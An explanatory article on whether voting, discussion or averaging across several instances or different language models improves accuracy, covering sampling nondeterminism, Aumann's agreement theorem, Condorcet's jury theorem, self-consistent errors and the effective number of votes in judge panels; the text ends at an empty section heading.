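# When a group of AI model instances outperforms one

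## What model instances share and how they can still differ

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed once people start using the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run the same model many times at once. Many AI systems use several runs on one task and combine the results by a vote, a discussion, a contest before a judge or a division of the work. The AI company Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a feature of this kind, added in October 2026, that lets one run of a Claude model write a program that starts many others in phases and combines their results.

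An *instance* is one run of a model with its own context (the text the model has to work from). Two instances of the same model share all their weights, so they share whatever gaps and errors training left. A second instance therefore gives a less independent opinion than a second doctor would. Groups of instances still do better than one in some settings and worse in others, depending on how the instances can still differ and on what "better than one" means.

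### How an instance produces an answer

A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the model. The model processes it as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model uses the prompt and the weights to compute a score for every token that could come next, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats the calculation on the longer text for each new token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 random picks.

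A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax, so a token with score s gets a probability proportional to e^(s/T). In an example from *GenAI and GraphRAG*, an online course from the database company Neo4j, three candidate words have probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at temperature 1. The probabilities become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at 0.5, and 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6% at 2. The ranking stays the same because the software divides every score by the same number. A higher temperature makes instances differ more often, but it does not give the model any new information. Users cannot always adjust the temperature. Anthropic's programming interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, according to the programming site Real Python.

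Two instances with the same prompt often produce different texts even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because of server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

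Such differences are tiny, but one changed token can change all the text that follows. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they matter most when a token's probability is between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy at temperature 0 varied by up to 9% when only the hardware and batch size changed.

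For practical purposes, two instances given the same prompt draw independently from the same distribution of answers. If the model gets a question right 60 times in 100, each instance has a 60% chance of getting it right. The most common answer is called the *modal answer*, and when it is wrong, extra instances will mostly repeat the same mistake. Instances differ only because of random sampling or because they receive different text.

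### Two senses of "shared prior"

Researchers often describe instances of one model as having a shared prior. They usually use the term loosely, to mean the tendencies and beliefs that instances have in common before they see the task, because they share weights or similar training. These tendencies are not necessarily consistent. For example, a model may answer a question differently when it is paraphrased.

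In the strict sense, which comes from Bayesian probability theory, a prior assigns a probability to every possible state of the world before any evidence comes in. A reasoner who learns something rules out the states that conflict with it and rescales the probabilities of the rest to get a posterior. Two people with a *common prior* start from the same probabilities, though they may later learn different things.

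Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. To prove the result, take the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. The first person's information divides this set into pieces, and her posterior must be the same in every piece, or it would not be common knowledge. The event's probability over the whole set is an average over the pieces, so it equals her posterior. By the same argument, it also equals the second person's posterior, so the two posteriors are equal.

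Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each makes one private toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they can't tell from the figure alone what the other saw, because three heads and a tail also lead to 2/3.

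In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that if two such people keep stating their posteriors and revising them, they always end in agreement, provided the possible information is finite. But for any number n, there is a case in which both repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps before agreeing. The figure they settle on may also differ from the one they would have reached by sharing all their evidence, although such cases are rare.

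*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) describes conversations in which people change their minds because the opinions they hear reveal new evidence. In the simplest case, two people with identical information agree from the first statement. So ideal reasoners with the same prior and the same evidence have nothing to learn from each other.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if the evidence given to individual language model instances adds no information about the correct answer beyond the context they all share, then no discussion among them does either, however long. In symbols, if I(Y; X₁,…,X_K | X) = 0, then I(Y; transcript | X) = 0, where Y is the correct answer, X is the shared context, and X₁ to X_K are the evidence given to individual instances. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory that says processing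 data cannot add information about anything outside the data. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the same inequality to show that a summary one instance passes to another cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context did, and may contain less.

Both results concern the best possible reader of the text, and real models fall short of that. A chess position contains everything needed to determine the best move, but finding it takes computation. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, a model with limited computation can gain from applying more of it to the same evidence, and discussion is one way to do that.

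Two instances that answer the same prompt differently have not disagreed in Aumann's sense, because their answers are different draws from the same probabilities. Aumann suggested that people who respect each other may still disagree because each suspects the other of errors in calculating posteriors, by which he meant systematic biases rather than slips of arithmetic. Instances of one model share their systematic biases and differ mostly in their slips.

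### What a group can still gain from

Voting among instances of the same model can still reduce sampling noise. If the model's most common answer is right but a single run sometimes misses it, a vote over several runs will find it more reliably (Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives the conditions). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Single runs averaged 67.0% correct, while a majority vote over five runs that had no access to one another's answers averaged 74.7%.

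A group can also explore different lines of reasoning. One instance may settle early on an approach and use all its computation on it, while another takes a slightly different first step and tries something else. This gain comes from the extra computation, and the instances don't need to communicate to get it. *PACE* separates three ways to use extra computation: more samples (independent runs, combined by a fixed rule such as a vote), more thinking (one longer run) and more agents (at least one run reads another's output). A single instance that thinks for longer can therefore get some of this gain.

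Once instances gather different evidence, by searching different sources or reading different documents, the theorem no longer rules out a gain from talking to each other. The evidence may even be useful only when combined. For example, to tell whether three fair coin tosses produced an odd number of heads, you need to know all three results, and knowing only one or two doesn't help at all.

The instances still have to combine their information, and in one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments they mostly failed. Five instances of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. They chose correctly 18.2% of the time after discussion and 7.7% of the time when they voted without discussion, while random guessing would give 25%. A single instance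 with all the evidence in its prompt chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the discussion. Every instance mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the discussions. Larger models may well do better.

Finally, a group provides more attempts to choose from. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. But if there is a reliable way to check answers, such as a test suite for a computer program, one correct attempt is enough, even if the rest fail.

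*PACE* also describes mixing different models as a way to improve performance, since their errors may overlap less. A *homogeneous group* cannot gain this way because its members all run the same model.

### Three ways to outperform one

A group can beat its average member, its best member, or a single instance with the same total budget. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from organizational psychology for the first two comparisons. A team shows *weak synergy* if it outperforms its members' average, and *strong synergy* if it matches or exceeds its best member.

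Suppose three instances of one model answer yes-or-no questions about a contract, and only the first has the contract in its context. It is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 60% of the time, and all three err independently. The average member scores 70%. A majority vote is right in these cases:

- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%
- the first and exactly one other are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%
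- only the first is wrong: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%

The group scores 79.2%, which is nine points above its average member and almost eleven below its best. It does no better in a comparison at equal budget, since a majority vote of three runs that all had the contract would score 97.2% if their errors were independent and 90% if they all erred on the same questions.

When every instance gets the same prompt, the first two comparisons are the same, because all members have the same expected accuracy and any member that scores best in a given test does so by luck. The best member is a meaningful standard when members have different evidence or run different models. Pappu and colleagues tested the case of different evidence with Lost at Sea, an exercise in which teams rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire. One member of each four-member team received the expert reasoning behind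 the correct ranking, and some teams consisted of four copies of one model. The teams' rankings had 55.6% more error than the informed member's own. Telling the teams who the expert was did not help (58.6%).

For teams of different models, "best member" can mean either the strongest single model or whichever member is right on each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, one of these teams scored 28% and its strongest model alone scored 29%. At least one member had the right answer on 47.5% of the questions. Pappu and colleagues measure their headline shortfall of 41.1% relative to that 47.5%, which a team could reach only by knowing which member to trust on each question.

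Published studies leave out the equal-budget comparison more often than any other. A discussion among five instances over three rounds takes 15 runs of the model, and the later runs also process the other instances' messages. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi held such discussions with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, each used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. The discussions reached 56.7% accuracy, while a vote over 16 independent answers reached 58.1% with fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy was within the margin of error.

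No single budget covers everything, so *PACE* tracks six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. A group can be credited with a gain only if the alternative gets at least as much of the chosen resources. An alternative that does as well with no more of them is enough to rule a gain out.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, discussion averaged 71.5%, 4.5 points above a single run but about three points below a vote over the answers the same instances gave before the discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies, five of which compared groups with both a single run and repeated sampling. Groups beat the single run in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared against repeated sampling. Most of the 53 were within the range of noise,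 and six of the nine studies began as sceptical audits, so these counts do not show how often groups win in general.

Tran and Kiela gave single instances and groups the same budget of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts. They tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five ways of organising a group. At every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning, they judge a single instance to be the best or statistically tied with the best. Their figures include some exceptions. For example, with 500 thinking tokens on one of the two question sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% as a single instance and 66% as a chain of instances. The budgets may not have been equal in practice there, because a single Gemini call tended to show much less thinking than its budget allowed, while the several calls of a group showed more.

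Their theory allows for exceptions, because its guarantee in favour of a single instance depends on that instance making full use of its context. Models use long or cluttered contexts imperfectly, so a group that filters the material or splits it up may recover more of what matters than one instance reading everything.

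## Voting among instances of one model

The simplest way to combine instances is to ask them all the same question, without showing them one another's answers, and return the answer that most of them give. Juries, committees and electorates use much the same procedure. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the central result about it in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

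Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the two premises of his theorem in modern form:

- Independence: whether one voter is right carries no information about whether the others are.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than 1/2.

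If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a majority of three voters is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

The probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. As more independent voters join, the proportion of correct votes settles near p, the probability that each vote is correct. Since p is above 1/2, the majority can fail to be correct only if the proportion falls below p by at least p − 1/2, and the chance of that shrinks to zero as voters join.

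The steady rise needs a separate argument. Suppose 2n + 1 people have voted and two more join. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the first vote had a margin of one. If the correct side was one vote behind, both newcomers must be right to rescue it, and if it was one vote ahead, both must be wrong to defeat it. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the resulting change in the majority's accuracy:

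C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [p(1 − p)]^(n+1) × (2p − 1)

Here C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 voters from 2n + 1. The last factor determines the sign, so extra voters help when p is above 1/2, make no difference when p equals 1/2, and hurt when p is below 1/2.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that a large enough group of voters is almost never wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conclusion untenable and traces it to the theorem's premises, which are rarely all true at once.

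### Voters who share their evidence

A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it does not make the votes independent. Voters may have heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. Any such common cause can push them towards the same mistake even if they never meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of jurors who are more lenient on sunny days. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, learning that one juror voted for innocence makes it more likely that the day was sunny, and therefore that the next juror voted the same way.

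In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) adapted Condorcet's theorem to jurors who share the same evidence. In their model, the truth about the defendant affects the votes only through that evidence. Once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent of one another, because each vote then depends only on how that juror happens to read it.

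When jurors see the same evidence, their votes are not independent to an observer who hasn't seen it, even if she knows the truth. If she knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted for innocence, she will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Under Condorcet's independence premise, the first ten votes would not change her prediction of the eleventh.

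Dietrich and List define the ideal interpretation of a body of evidence as the verdict that the best possible reader would draw from it. That verdict can be false, for instance if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. They assume each juror reaches the ideal interpretation with a probability above 1/2, whatever the evidence. The law of large numbers then applies to each body of evidence separately, so the majority verdict converges to the ideal interpretation as the jury grows. The probability that the majority is right therefore converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

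For example, suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, and each juror reaches the ideal interpretation of the evidence 80% of the time. A single juror is right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. Three jurors are right in 81.7%, and no jury can exceed 90%. When the evidence misleads, a larger jury does worse because its majority is more likely to follow the evidence.

This limit holds even when the vote is unanimous. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty and that the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The probability of guilt then never exceeds 90%, however many jurors all vote to convict. A court that required a 95% probability of guilt could never convict, even with the unanimous jury of ten million that Dietrich and List imagine.

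### Independence or competence

Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that there is no sense of "probability" under which both of the theorem's premises are justified.

We first look at one particular case, with its evidence and all the other common causes held fixed. Independence is then a safe assumption, but nobody can tell whether competence holds. An observer may see that the evidence points strongly to guilt and infer that most jurors will vote that way. Then p is close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if he is innocent. To find out which, she would need to know whether he is guilty, which is what the vote is meant to determine.

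If a case is drawn at random from a large class, such as all criminal trials, competence is plausible because misleading cases are presumably a minority. But independence fails, because one juror's error is a sign that the case is misleading. People who defend the theorem usually assume a random case when they argue for competence and a fixed case when they argue for independence.

The competence-sensitive jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Dietrich and Spiekermann, resolves the conflict by letting p vary from case to case. It still assumes independence within each case, but it replaces the competence assumption with the requirement that, for any ε > 0, cases with p = 1/2 + ε are at least as common as cases with p = 1/2 − ε. Majority accuracy then still rises with group size, but it converges to the share of cases in which p is above 1/2, plus half the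 share in which p is exactly 1/2.

The premise pairs cases in this way because their effects cancel. A group of any size is right in a case with p = 0.7 exactly as often as it is wrong in a case with p = 0.3, so only the surplus of easier cases affects how accuracy changes with group size. Without this balance, accuracy is no longer guaranteed to rise, and Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that larger groups can do worse even if most cases are easy.

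### Convergence to the modal answer

These theorems are about human voters, and applying them to a language model is an inference. The instances' common causes are the weights and the prompt, both fixed once the question is asked. Their votes on a given question are therefore independent almost by construction, and competence is the doubtful premise.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports figures that match both halves of Dietrich's argument. It analyses published answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to 500 competition mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each problem in each of five sessions. Across all the problems, the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same problem was 0.40, because some problems are much harder than others. With the problem held fixed, the correlation was about 0.0007.

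A model can also misread clear evidence the same way most of the time, which Dietrich and List rule out by assuming that jurors read any evidence correctly more often than not. As the number of instances grows, their vote converges to the model's most common answer, and accuracy on a set of questions converges to the share for which that answer is right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gives an early proof of this for language models. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) extends the result to two-way votes in which some ballots count for neither side. The accuracy of a very large vote then depends only on how deceptive the questions are.

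The speed of convergence depends on the margin γ, which is the probability of the modal answer minus that of the runner-up. According to a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), a vote among K instances returns the modal answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers. With four possible answers and a margin of 0.5, 33 instances guarantee the modal answer with 95% probability. With a margin of 0.2 the guarantee takes 205. Real votes usually settle sooner than this worst-case bound requires. A rougher estimate in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) puts the number at about 4/γ² when two answers share nearly all the probability, or 100 for a margin of 0.2. In both formulas, halving the margin quadruples the number of instances needed.

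If a question has only two options, the modal answer is right exactly when a single instance is right more than half the time. With three or more options, a model can be wrong most of the time and still win the vote, provided its errors scatter. Liu compares two cases with three options. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 in both. If one wrong option has the remaining 0.6, three votes are right 35.2% of the time and a very large vote is always wrong. If the two wrong options have 0.3 each, three votes are right 42.4% of the time and a very large vote is always right. (Ties are broken at random.)

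Much of the gain from voting in Bay and Yearick's data came from wrong answers differing from one another. The small Llama model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45% of them.

### Two worked examples

Two imaginary sets of two-option questions show how a vote can behave as it grows.

In set (a), a single instance is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions, 0.6 on another 20% and 0.3 on the remaining 20%. One instance therefore scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 66%. A majority vote among three instances raises accuracy to 89.6% on the first group and 64.8% on the second but lowers it to 21.6% on the third, for an overall score of 71.0%.

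In set (b), the probability of a correct answer is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half, so one instance scores 67.5%. A majority vote among three instances raises accuracy to 97.2% on the first half and lowers it to 42.5% on the second, which gives 69.9% overall.

| Number of votes | Accuracy on set (a) | Accuracy on set (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 71.0% | 69.9% |
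| 5 | 73.4% | 69.9% |
| 15 | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| 101 | 79.6% | 57.8% |
| Limit | 80% | 50% |

Accuracy on set (a) rises at every step towards 80%, the share of questions on which an instance is right more than half the time. Accuracy on set (b) peaks at five votes and then falls. By 15 votes it is lower than a single instance's accuracy, and it ends at 50%.

Liu's formula explains why accuracy rises and then falls as votes are added. The effect of two extra votes depends on a power of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a single instance answers correctly. This product is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.2475 when p is 0.45, and the smaller number shrinks much faster as the power increases. Five votes already get 99.1% of the easy questions right, so more votes can add almost nothing there. On the harder half, p is so close to 1/2 that accuracy keeps falling for hundreds of votes.

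Neither set meets the balance condition of the competence-sensitive theorem, because set (a) has questions at 0.3 but none at 0.7, and set (b) has questions at 0.45 but none at 0.55. The condition is sufficient for a rise but not necessary, as set (a) shows.

The examples also show why single-run accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a model for voting. If (a) and (b) described two models on the same test, (b) would be more accurate with one run but less accurate with a vote of three. Liu's *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports such a reversal between real models. The model that is weaker on a single run may vary more between runs, so a vote can correct more of its mistakes, while the stronger one may make the same mistakes each time.

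A developer also cannot safely extrapolate from a few small votes. Someone who tried one, three and five votes on set (b) would see no sign of the later fall. Liu proves that, without further assumptions about the questions, no finite list of such measurements determines the limit.

### Gains and losses in practice

Voting became a standard technique for language models under the name *self-consistency*, coined by Wang and colleagues (2023). They had a model write out its reasoning and answer several times at a temperature above 0, then took the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 56.5% with one run to 74.4% with a vote over 40 runs. The guide also states that accuracy always improves with more samples, which set (b) disproves.

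Later measurements show accuracy levelling off, as the theory predicts. On the 500 competition problems, Bay and Yearick found that the small Llama model was right about 27% of the time with one attempt. Voting raised this to 45% by about 64 attempts, with little change from there up to 256. They also analysed records of 10,000 attempts per problem on GSM8K. Voting raised Llama 3 8B from 77% to 87% and the larger Llama 3 70B from 93% to 97%. On most of the problems that voting still got wrong, at least one attempt had found the right answer, but a vote can only select the most common answer.

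Accuracy can also fall on real questions as votes are added. Chen and colleagues (2024), whose results Liu summarises, had GPT-3.5 vote on multiple-choice physics questions, and accuracy rose and then fell as they added calls to the model. They attribute this to a mixture of easy and hard questions, as in set (b). Liu also cites Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that accuracy declined slightly as they added votes by GPT-4 Turbo in a two-option judging task.

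With recent models, voting sometimes has too small an effect to matter. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a test of four models on legal documents. On 30 items, a vote over three answers to an identical request changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. When the conditions varied between the three calls, voting raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points on those items, but results on 93 others were mixed, including a loss of 1.02 points for one model. Voting should have little effect on models that nearly always give the same answer to the same question, because it can only remove variation between answers. The sample is small, though, and voting may help more on other tasks.

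### Errors that every instance repeats

The hardest errors for a vote to correct are those the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these *self-consistent errors*. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if another model judged that all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

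They applied this test to nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or even slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of their mistakes. A vote among instances can correct only inconsistent errors, so if the trend continues in current models, which are much more capable than these, voting will tend to help less as models improve.

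Self-consistent errors also make agreement misleading. Many systems treat disagreement between samples as a warning that an answer may be wrong. One such method, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Tan and colleagues scored it by how often it rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, it scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Unanimous instances may be reliably right or reliably wrong, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which.

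Self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made one.

### Repeated judging by one model

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score the output of other models. The scores are noisy, and since they are numbers, the natural way to combine several is to average them. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, a paper by Lail and Markham (2026) of the company Composo AI, measured how much averaging helps. It used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a test in which each example has a request and four responses, one of which is known to be the best. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10 in a separate call, and it passed an example only if it scored the best response higher than all the others.

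With extended reasoning off and temperature set to 1.0, GPT-5.4 passed on 71.7% of the examples with one score per response and 81.5% with the average of eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by about as much, from 72.3% to 82.7%. Three scores per response gave roughly 70% of the gain.

Part of this improvement comes from breaking ties. A single whole-number score often tied two responses, and ties counted as failures. Ties occurred in 20.4% of the examples with one score and in 4.5% with eight. If every tie in the single-score test had been between the best response and one other, breaking ties at random would have added about ten points, as much as averaging did. It would have added less if some ties were between poorer responses, so the share of the gain that comes from tie-breaking is uncertain. Lail and Markham describe averaging as a way to control noise and do not claim that it adds any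 new judgement.

Averaging helped even at temperature 0, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.1%, probably because rounding differences still made the scores vary.

The two smaller GPT-5.4 models gained more, with mini improving by 14.4 points and nano by 19.1. That brought nano to 71.4%, almost level with a single score from the full model, at 0.4 times the cost. However, with eight scores each, mini picked the same winner as the full model on only 78.7% of the examples, and nano levelled off at about 70%.

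Psychologists have found a similar effect in people. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked people factual questions with numerical answers, then asked each person to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess. The benefit was larger when the second guess came weeks later, and averaging with someone else's guess helped even more.

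A simple formula explains this pattern. If a person's guesses are off by b on average and vary around that average with variance s², the expected squared error of the mean of k independent guesses is b² + s²/k. Averaging shrinks only the second term. People who guess again immediately probably remember their first guess and stay close to it, so the two guesses are not independent, though a delay weakens the memory. Another person has a different b, which may partly cancel the first person's. Instances of one model don't see each other's answers, so they resemble a person who has completely forgotten the first guess, but they all have the same b. If a judge model overrates long responses, averaging more of its scores won't correct that.

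## Shared errors and the number of effective votes

A vote cannot correct a mistake that every instance makes. One remedy is to replace the copies with models from different developers, whose different weights might lead them to make mistakes on different questions. Researchers have tested this mainly with panels of judges, in which several models label or grade the same items. Models in mixed panels repeat one another's mistakes less often than copies of one model do, but their mistakes are still far from independent.

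### The effective-votes formula

To measure how often two models err together, write down a 1 for each question that a model gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right. The *error correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the two models' lists. If the models have error rates e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share e₁₂ of the questions, it equals

(e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

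Two models that each miss 30% of the questions would both be wrong on 9% of them if their errors were independent. With an error correlation of 0.391, they would both be wrong on about 17%.

Now take k models with the same error rate e, and suppose every pair has the same correlation r. A single model's list has variance v = e(1 − e). The share of the panel that is wrong varies from question to question with variance

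(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For n independent voters, the same variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of *effective votes*:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to discount the answers of respondents who resemble one another. The k votes all count when r = 0 and amount to a single vote when r = 1. For nine models with a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here, so going from nine models to a thousand would add less than 0.4 of an effective vote.

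The number of effective votes does not measure accuracy. At the correlation of 0.40 in Bay and Yearick's data, any number of copies of their small Llama model amounts to at most 2.5 effective votes. Voting still helped that model a great deal, which the formula misses because it ignores whether the wrong answers differ from one another. The formula also counts it as correlation when some questions are harder for every voter, even if the voters answer each question independently.

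### Nine judges from seven model families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from an experiment by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 people for every item. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset and counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

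Kohli also simulated a panel of independent judges. The simulation used how often each real judge confused one label with another, measured separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. It drew each judge's vote independently, 10,000 times per item.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
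| Accuracy of the panel's vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of the simulated panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

The panel scored 8 to 22 points below its simulated counterpart and never clearly beat its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

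The simulation allows for some items being harder than others, but three levels of human disagreement are a crude guide to which items are hard for a model. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall with three levels and 13.5% with ten, and a finer measure might explain more. The simulated score shows what judges with unrelated blind spots could achieve, and it may be higher than any real panel can reach.

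Kohli then tried other ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error pattern from how the judges agree and disagree, without knowing the right answers. A second method gave more weight to judges that had been more accurate on other items. Across the three datasets and a fourth test, neither method closed more than 11% of the shortfall. Weights designed to cancel correlated errors closed 21% of it on the fourth test but made the AlphaNLI result worse than a plain vote. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 all left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

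### Shared errors or shared readings

The answers counted as correct in this experiment are majority opinions, and many of the items are contested. Suppose one sentence describes a man standing at a bus stop and the other says he is waiting for a bus. Some people will think the second follows from the first, and others will disagree. If 55 people out of 100 choose one label and all nine models choose the other, Kohli's method records nine errors, although the models may share a reasonable minority reading.

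This clearly happened on some items. Of the 51 that every judge got "wrong", 36 were in the third of the sample with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label was chosen by half the people. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

But contested items explain only part of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 effective votes. In the fourth test, RewardBench, judges choose the better of two responses, and each pair has a fixed correct answer. The nine judges were worth 1.99 effective votes there, and the panel's accuracy of 92.7% was below the best judge's 95.5%.

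Kohli also drew ten labels per item at random from the human labels, which amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. These draws are independent on any given item, so the number falls below ten only because people disagree more on some items than on others. This variation also contributes to the models' lower figures, but those figures also reflect mistakes that people are less likely to share.

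Another way to handle contested items is to stop treating the majority label as the truth. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three datasets and compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. The panel came as close to the full set of human labels as, on average, 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Scored against the majority label, the same models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Allowing for legitimate disagreement therefore helps, but not enough to make a large panel worth many people.

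Li and colleagues also measured how many different directions the models' deviations from human opinion took, and got higher figures, from 4.2 to 6.5. They showed that a panel can become more varied by this measure while moving further from the human labels.

### The average member and the best member

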